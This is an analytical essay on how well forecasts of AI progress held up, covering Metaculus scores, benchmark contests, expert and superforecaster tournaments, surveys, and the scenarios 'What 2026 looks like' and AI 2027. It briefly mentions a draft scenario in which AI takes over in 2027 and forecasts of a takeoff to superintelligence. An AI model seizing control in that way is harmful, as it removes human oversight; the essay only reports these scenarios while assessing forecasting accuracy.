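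A March 2023 analysis of Metaculus's record reported that the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the analysis concluded that the crowd's forecasts were close to random.

Two months later, Metaculus (2023) objected in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. The full set had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. Averaged over the whole time each question was open, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182.

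The reply also argued that 0.207 is a better score than it looks, since nobody can score well on questions that are close to toss-ups. To test how much of the result luck could explain, Metaculus treated the crowd's average forecast on each question as the true probability and simulated the outcomes many times. Even with perfect calibration, the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

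The data are consistent with good calibration, but with 64 questions, only a fairly large error would rule it out. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely. Someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen.

A tougher baseline than answering 50% every time is to always give the share of AI questions that resolve "yes". In the March 2023 data that share was about 37%, and giving that answer every time would score 0.23. By this standard, a score of 0.237 is no better than chance. The community's 0.207 on the full set is about a tenth better than 0.23, and the Metaculus Prediction's 0.182 is about a fifth better. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of questions differ and no forecaster knew the 37% in advance. Still, the crowd seems to have known something about AI, though not a great deal.

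The crowd did better when it forecast a number or a date. For these questions Metaculus used the *continuous ranked probability score*, which is the average of the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the answer be below $x$?" Lower scores are again better. On 88 such questions about AI, the Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range.

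The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.103 here, slightly worse than the simple median. A Metaculus researcher explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst of these questions, and that the adjustment that moves forecasts away from the middle increased the overconfidence. The same adjustment may well have helped on the yes-or-no questions, so the best way to combine forecasts about AI may depend on the type of question.

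Many of the questions in both sets covered topics other than what AI systems can do, such as company funding, new laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields. The crowd's score on those questions is little help in deciding whether to trust an old forecast of AGI. Metaculus itself warned that a good record across all the questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular one.

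### Benchmarks, computing power, money and papers

Coefficient Giving's study of 69 resolved AI questions comes closer to separating these subjects. The grant-maker, then called Open Philanthropy, commissioned the questions in 2019, and forecasters competed for prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction on each question when the question closed to new forecasts.

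Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. Forecasts on the AI questions averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the AI forecasts did no better than an even spread. Prieto suggested that the AI questions might be harder or might have attracted less careful forecasting. Forecasters averaged 1.766 in an earlier round of AI questions, but that round had only 11 resolved numerical questions, and its participants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts.

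Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers on AI topics. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that error was small enough to be due to chance.

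One interpretation is that AI systems were improving on tests faster than people expected, while their effects on the wider world lagged behind. Prieto had doubts about this interpretation. One of the computing measures tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers published in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

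Even so, the right adjustment to an old forecast depends on its category. Dillon's results suggest lowering the probability that an event will happen, especially at long range, while Prieto's suggest raising the forecast of a benchmark score. Applying the same correction to every old forecast about AI would make some of them worse.

Prieto also tested whether accuracy fell with lead time, measured from the day a question closed to the day it resolved, and found no effect. But this is weak evidence that accuracy holds up. The 95% confidence interval for the change in score ran from −0.002 to 0.002, which must be per day, since 69 questions couldn't give such a precise estimate per year. Over a year, the interval allows a change of about 0.7 in either direction, and a loss that large would erase the forecasters' average advantage over spreading probability evenly across the outcomes. The test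 also compared different questions, so differences in difficulty could have hidden a real effect, as they did for niplav.

### Newer forecasts

Metaculus published its AI analysis in May 2023, and Prieto last updated the tournament results in June 2023. Most of the tournament questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. These scores therefore can't be used to judge how well forecasters handled the faster growth in time horizons that METR measured from 2024 onwards. Other sources provide a few later outcomes, including those of AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but too few to repeat these analyses at each lead time.

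Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, have produced much larger samples than the forecasting sites. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026) examines the calibration of 188,509 resolved markets on Polymarket alone. But these samples provide little evidence about accuracy at long lead times, because Polymarket opened only in 2020 and traders have good reason to avoid tying up their money for years.

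On Polymarket and Kalshi, prices in the last hour before resolution are close to the true frequencies. More than a month ahead, they are too close to 50%. An event priced at 70% a month before resolution happens about 75% of the time. Dillon's correction for PredictionBook instead moves forecasts toward 50%, turning 70% into 64% even for lead times under a year. A correction that works for one group of forecasters can therefore make another group's forecasts worse.

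## How forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

Few of the forecasts in those large collections are about what AI systems can do. Four smaller exercises between 2021 and 2026 collected forecasts of AI capabilities: a paid contest, a tournament, an online survey and a standing panel of experts. In most cases the forecasters expected too little progress, but the size of their errors varied enormously, and some forecasts were almost exactly right.

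### The benchmark contest

Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind covered four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. The forecasters missed badly on MATH. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, expecting 57.1% by June 2022, when the result was about 68%. The MMLU miss was much smaller in percentage points than the MATH miss, but both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters did well on video recognition. On the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a model can still recognise images that someone has altered to fool it, progress fell short of the 70.4% they expected.

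Google announced Minerva on the day the MATH question resolved. If it had waited until the next day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of too low.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit alone had kept the MMLU result out of his 90% range. He didn't think it excused his MATH forecast, since he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and an interest in AI, who could enter any distribution they liked. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, a score that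 Minerva reached four years earlier.

One of Steinhardt's readers suggested looking at what usually happens after researchers publish a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. When the contest opened, researchers had tried very few models on MATH, so a low score was weak evidence that the problems were hard for AI. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted this was easy to say afterwards.

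The next round of forecasts was more accurate. The MATH result for June 2023 was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, so he had expected slightly too much progress. The MMLU result, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives as 86.4%, was at his 66th percentile. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes this round as another underestimate, which is true only of MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar to Steinhardt's, and he judged them slightly better than his own.

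These forecasters did better partly because they knew about Minerva and started from its score of 50.3%. On MMLU, the Hypermind forecasters again guessed too low. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Effort may also have helped. In 2022, Steinhardt had the impression from hallway conversations that AI researchers would have done even worse than the contest forecasters. A year later, he compared written forecasts from people who had thought about the numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate.

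That year was also easier to forecast. The best MATH score rose by 19 points, compared with 43 the year before. Another 43-point rise would have taken it to about 94%, and the same forecasts would probably have been much less accurate.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on AI and other global risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then forecast again. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

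Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave a probability of 21.4% to the outcome on MATH, 25% to that on MMLU and 43.5% to that on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages. Superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

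The three benchmark figures seem to be the chances that each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If the forecasters were calibrated, such figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so they would average 50% rather than 100%. The experts averaged 30%. If the benchmarks were independent, calibrated forecasters would have an average that low about 12% of the time, so the experts may just have been unlucky. The superforecasters averaged 12%, and an average that low would happen less than 1% of the time.

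But the benchmarks weren't independent, because the same new models raised the scores on all three. If the scores had moved in perfect step, they would count as only one surprise, and even the superforecasters' result would have had about a one-in-eight chance of happening. The olympiad result makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, although it also came from AI getting better at mathematics.

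Some of the difference between the groups came from who had heard about Minerva. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva scored 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggested that the superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better only because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Their forecasts were still lower than the experts'.

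The tournament's participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It probably beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend. The no-change method did well because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Its results here don't justify using it to forecast AI benchmarks, since it would have been badly wrong on MATH.

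The tournament also showed that accurate short-range forecasters did not share a view of the distant future. The correlations between participants' accuracy on questions about 2024 and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so that accuracy was almost no help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to prefer.

### The 2025 survey and the release of o3

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The 421 who took part came mostly through its newsletter and social media posts. As a group they expected fast progress, and half thought machines would be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030.

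The median forecasts were good on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research and scores a human expert baseline at 1, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecast for OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks, was too low (forecast 60%, result 72.6%). SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, came in below its forecast (forecast 88%, result 80.9%). The worst miss on a benchmark was for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

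The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, raising the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI's review of the survey found that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it.

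In January 2025, a forecast made before the announcement was only a few weeks old, but its starting value was already too low by a factor of twelve.

Forecasters who answered after the o3 announcement had a clear advantage. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, came 41st of 413 ranked forecasters but eighth of the 138 who answered before the announcement. So 33 of the top 41, or 80%, had answered after it, compared with 67% of all ranked forecasters.

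The new starting value of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the survey used Epoch AI's tests for the final result, so people who started from 24% were comparing figures that didn't quite match. The highest score that Epoch AI later measured for o3 was 18.7%. The reviewer at Epoch AI had expected the year-end score to be well above 50%, and blamed that forecast partly on reacting too strongly to o3. In the experiments by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, by contrast, people reacted too little to strong evidence.

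Respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because strong results on cybersecurity tasks would attract scrutiny. So part of their mistake was about what companies would report rather than what AI could do.

The forecasters did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024.

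The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the revenue figure given in the survey. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, since actual revenue rose 4.8-fold. Showing people an old number in a survey can thus make their forecasts out of date from the start.

Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity (60% likely), for chemical, biological and nuclear threats (30%), and for model autonomy (65%). OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

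Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, with an average of 81%. (Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so that part of the calculation may be out of date.) These ranges were far better than those in the first Hypermind round. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

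People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. A forecaster can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that a system with excellent scores will be far from replacing human workers.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions are about the end of 2026, so its final results will come after that.

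### Early results from LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Most of its questions are still open, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level expected by the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed.

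A reader objected that the test set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. The top four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so on this view GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already solve. With so few problems, a model that solves five could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 58%. But the panel was asked to forecast the best published score, so its forecast for 2026 is still too low even if GPT-5.2 was lucky.

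Early results like this one can also exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. The best score on a fixed test can go up but not down, so a forecast that is too low may fail years before its deadline, while one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. LEAP's early misses are real, but nobody can yet say what share of its forecasts will turn out too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

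The public's forecast was already wrong, and the experts' forecast could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year. To go from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours on 31 December, the 80% horizon would have to double about every 216 days. That is close to METR's original estimate of 207 days for the 50% horizon, which had already produced a projection that was far too low for Claude Opus 4.6. If the 80% horizon instead doubled every 131 days, the rate METR measured for the 50% horizon since 2023, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

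The experts also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching that from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 takes about one and a quarter doublings, or one every two and a half to three years. Medians from separate questions don't always fit together, since different people may be in the middle of each. Even so, these answers are hard to explain unless many of the experts expected progress to slow sharply. If the horizon doubled every 207 days from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in February 2027.

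In LEAP's longest-range capability forecast, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. LEAP (2025) collected these answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, as part of its second survey.

History gives little guidance on this question because mathematicians have solved only one of the seven Millennium Problems, as the interviewer noted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a harder version of the question, since it requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast among its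 17 forecasters was December 2035. They were more optimistic than LEAP's experts, since they expected this harder achievement at least as soon as the experts expected the easier one.

AI developers claimed new proofs in autumn 2026, which could make the 60% forecast on LEAP's question look far too cautious. But the question requires that a prize problem actually be solved and that AI make a substantial contribution. If mathematicians accept a proof but disagree about how much the AI contributed, the forecast will be hard to judge.

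### Did the errors grow with lead time?

The table lists the forecasts by lead time. Where forecasters gave a full distribution, it shows the probability they assigned to the outcome or the outcome's percentile in that distribution.

| Lead time | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours |
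| 11 months | Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 11 months | Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| 11 months | Hypermind, August 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| 11 months | Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | Outcome at 41st percentile | 69.6% |
| 11 months | Steinhardt, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | Outcome at 66th percentile | 86.4% |
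| About 1 year | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| About 1 year | AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| About 1 year | AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| About 1 year | AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| About 1 year | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| About 1 year | AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
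| About 1 year | AI Digest survey | Public concern, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% |
| About 1 year | LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 23 months | Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| About 2 years | 2022 tournament | MATH | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened |
| About 2 years | 2022 tournament | MMLU | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Happened |
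| About 2 years | 2022 tournament | QuALITY | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Happened |
| About 3 years | 2022 tournament | Gold at the mathematical olympiad | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| 47 months | Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | About 52% | At least 94.8% |
| 5 years | LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% already |
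| 15 years | LEAP experts, 2025 | AI help on a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% | Open |

Lead time explains little of the difference between these results. Among benchmark forecasts made about a year ahead, errors range from less than one percentage point on FrontierMath to almost 38 points on MATH. The longer-range forecasts include no success like the one on FrontierMath, but they come from only a few exercises and concern different questions. Comparing them with the short-range forecasts therefore has the same problem that niplav found on PredictionBook.

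The Hypermind forecasts of MATH don't have that problem, because the same people forecast the same benchmark for several dates. Their forecasts were 38 points too low after 11 months and 49 points too low after 23 months. The gap after 47 months was at least 43 points, since a model had reached 94.8% by January 2025. On this scale, most of the error appeared in the first year, and it hardly grew after that.

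Part of the reason is that no score can be higher than 100%. Measured by the share of problems that models got wrong, the forecast error did grow. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 1.8 times as many wrong answers as there actually were. For June 2023 they expected 2.6 times as many, and for June 2025 about nine times as many.

Even so, most of the later error came from missing one jump. The forecasters expected the score to rise by about 8 points in the year after June 2022 and 39 points in the three years after it. Adding those rises to Minerva's 50.3% gives about 59% for June 2023 and 90% for June 2025. This reduces the error from 49 points to 11 for 2023, and from at least 43 points to at least 5 for 2025. The forecasters predicted the gains after June 2022 much more accurately than the scores themselves, so a reader who knew about Minerva could have corrected most of the later error.

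The year mattered because a single release can prove many forecasts wrong at once. Minerva did so in 2022, and o3 might have done the same in 2025 if two-thirds of the ranked respondents hadn't answered after it. The table's 22 rows therefore contain only a handful of independent surprises, too few to show whether forecasters are getting better. The 2025 survey suggests that they are, but LEAP's forecasts from later that year suggest otherwise.

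Accuracy depended at least as much on which quantity was being forecast. Respondents to AI Digest's survey made their forecasts at about the same time and for the same date, but their forecasts were nearly perfect for FrontierMath, too low by almost half for revenue, and too high by a factor of three for public concern. In the 2021 contest, forecasters expected too little progress on mathematics and too much on robustness to altered images. No single correction would have improved all of these forecasts, and the same was true in the tournament that Prieto analysed.

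It is less clear how much the choice of forecaster matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from Steinhardt's results that his own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated, and that the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress most. But the 2023 comparison rests on two questions, and on MATH Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better, because its range was narrower and still contained the result. The 2022 tournament gives stronger evidence that AI experts expected more progress than superforecasters and were closer to the truth. It doesn't show how much of the experts' advantage came from understanding AI better and how much from seeing the latest results sooner.

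Extending a trend sometimes gives more accurate forecasts than either group does. The election forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, but the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. To help settle the disagreement, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend on ForecastBench, a test of how accurately language models predict real events, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In October 2025 they projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

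AI models had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The projected date was a few months too late, but parity came well inside the projection's interval. In a LEAP survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to *beat* the human score by 2028. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people read these results. The July results overlap too much to show that any AI system is better than the superforecasters, so their forecast is still unresolved.

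## How detailed scenarios and public predictions held up

In contests and surveys, forecasters give one number at a time. Some forecasters also write scenarios, which are dated stories in which each development leads to the next. A long scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 35 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 2.5%. Checking which kinds of claim held up is therefore more useful than checking whether the whole scenario came true.

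### The 2021 scenario

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described each year from 2022 to 2026, writing each one as if his account of the previous years had come true. He published it in August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and said he fully expected the world to diverge from his scenario quickly.

The table compares some of Kokotajlo's main claims with what happened. It draws on Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and on *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo reviewed his own scenario.

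| Year in the scenario | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but shallow | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue repays this in about a year | Collier counts this as broadly correct |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 |
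| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI propaganda spreads widely | Much less than he expected |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | An AI did this in late 2022, with a qualification |
| 2025 | Developers gain more from running models for longer than from making them bigger | Collier counts this as a hit |
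| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Kokotajlo and Collier both count this as a hit |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with rival censorship and propaganda | It did not |

Kokotajlo expected some events too late and others too early. Export controls arrived about two years before he predicted and the Diplomacy result about three years before, while the chip factories came later than he predicted. The Diplomacy result is weaker than it sounds. Kokotajlo recalls that the AI, Cicero, matched human players only when they didn't know they were playing against a machine.

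Kokotajlo's biggest miss was on propaganda. He had imagined a religious coalition with its own email, social network and payment system, all running on AI that nudged users towards its views. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but was very unsure how large the real effect is, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the scenario's claims about 2022 through 2024. The grader judged 19 of 35 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 completely wrong. The share judged completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

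Accuracy appeared to fall with lead time, but the subject also changed, so the 2024 chapter might have scored badly even if Kokotajlo had written it a year before the events. He put most of his claims about propaganda and censorship in that chapter, and the grader had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society.

The grades are also rough, since the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. One of the claims that most impressed the grader was that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. Collier counted it as a miss, because companies did train some bigger models that year. Kokotajlo hadn't said how much bigger a model would have to be to count as substantially bigger.

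### How much of its fame is selection?

People remember this scenario because it did well. If fifty people had each written a scenario in 2021, and each scenario had a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Readers would then hear about that one and forget the others.

Kokotajlo wrote his scenario for a workshop linked to a wider project, which the research group AI Impacts describes in *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). The group ran two small workshops where people wrote short histories of the future. It had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios and put only some of the results in its public collection, so nobody can properly count the others.

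Kokotajlo expected critics to say later that his errors showed poor judgement, and he challenged them to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair answer to someone who claims they would have known better. But it doesn't address selection, because the most accurate scenario of its year could still have been lucky.

Some evidence suggests that the scenario's accuracy wasn't luck. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published it, when most of the events it described were still in the future, so at least some of his reputation came before the results. Getting 19 claims right by luck is also much less likely than getting one right, though many of the 19 depended on the same assumption that language models would keep improving.

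A second kind of selection comes from where the story stops. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year, and that he put it aside because he found the takeover difficult to write. The published scenario therefore leaves out his boldest claims, and readers who expected AGI to be decades away could agree with it without noticing that it was leading to an AI takeover.

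A fairer test is to choose a forecaster first and then see how accurate their next forecast is. Kokotajlo's second scenario can be tested this way because it was famous before any of it could be checked.

### AI 2027 and the pace method

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. In their scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, AI takes over coding at the leading company, which speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives around the end of the year.

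AI 2027 describes faster progress than the people who wrote it expected. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo kept the 2027 date because he still considered it the single most likely year, although his median estimate had moved to 2028.

The authors have kept the scenario in use with a method that has four steps. They write down a dated path, wait, estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the path, and then rescale the dates that are still to come. If the scenario starts on date $s$ and puts an event on date $D$, and reality moves at a fraction $r$ of the predicted pace, the new date is

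$$s+\frac{D-s}{r}.$$

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates $r$, the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario's, at about 65%. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence fills 2027, so it begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in December 2027, and end after about 51, in June 2029. The takeoff itself would last more than 18 months instead of 12.

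A further adjustment for expected slower growth in computing power and the number of human researchers moved the forecast takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also overestimated progress on that benchmark.

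*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. The table applies the formula to several of the published estimates, without adjusting for slower growth later.

| Pace | Which estimate | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario itself | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
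| 58% | February, lowest average across categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 84% | February, median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 70% | August, low end | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | August, middle case | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | August, high end | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The method has an advantage over discarding the scenario or repeating it unchanged, because it keeps the scenario's order of events but replaces the guessed speed with a measured one. It can also move dates earlier or later. But the measurement is much less reliable than a single percentage makes it seem.

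### What the pace figure leaves out

The February estimates run from 58% to 84% because the authors averaged the same results in different ways. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than measures of ability are. Their reason is sensible, but the choice changes the projected start of the takeoff by up to eleven months.

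The same measure can look on time or behind depending on which version of a forecast it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path in the original graph, which contained an error. A reader who saved the graph in 2025 would conclude that progress was well behind, even though rerunning the model would suggest it was on time.

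Part of the rise from 65% in February to 70–90% in August comes from a change in which predictions were counted rather than from faster progress. In August, Lifland and colleagues dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, one of which was the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The two figures therefore measure different things, though an outdated target may be a poor guide to the current pace.

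Kokotajlo and his colleagues also included a prediction about public concern, their biggest error, when they calculated the pace of AI progress. Readers pointed out that public attention doesn't determine how fast AI improves, and that the calculated pace would have been higher without this prediction. Kokotajlo replied that perhaps they should have left it out.

The authors also grade themselves, and they have to estimate some of the results, including *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The writer of the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and noted that the authors had scored its pace at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the low score came mainly from a mistake about the starting value. He and his colleagues had since concluded that uplift was lower in early 2025 than they thought at the time, but that it had grown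 at about the rate they expected.

For example, suppose forecasters believe AI makes research 1.30 times as fast today and expect 1.50 in a year. The true value today is 1.14, and it rises to 1.34 over the year. Uplift has grown by 0.20, as they predicted. But if they measure from their original 1.30, it appears to have grown by only 0.04, a fifth of the predicted amount. The pace method would then stretch the time until every later date by a factor of five, even though the growth rate needed no correction.

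Stretching the dates also assumes that a delay will keep growing in proportion. By the end of 2025, nine months in, a pace of 65% had put reality about three months behind the scenario. The takeoff would start in April 2027 if progress then continued at the scenario's full speed, or that December if it continued at 65%. The 2025 results are consistent with either path.

The 2021 scenario is a warning here. With export controls early and chip factories late, no single pace could have corrected it.

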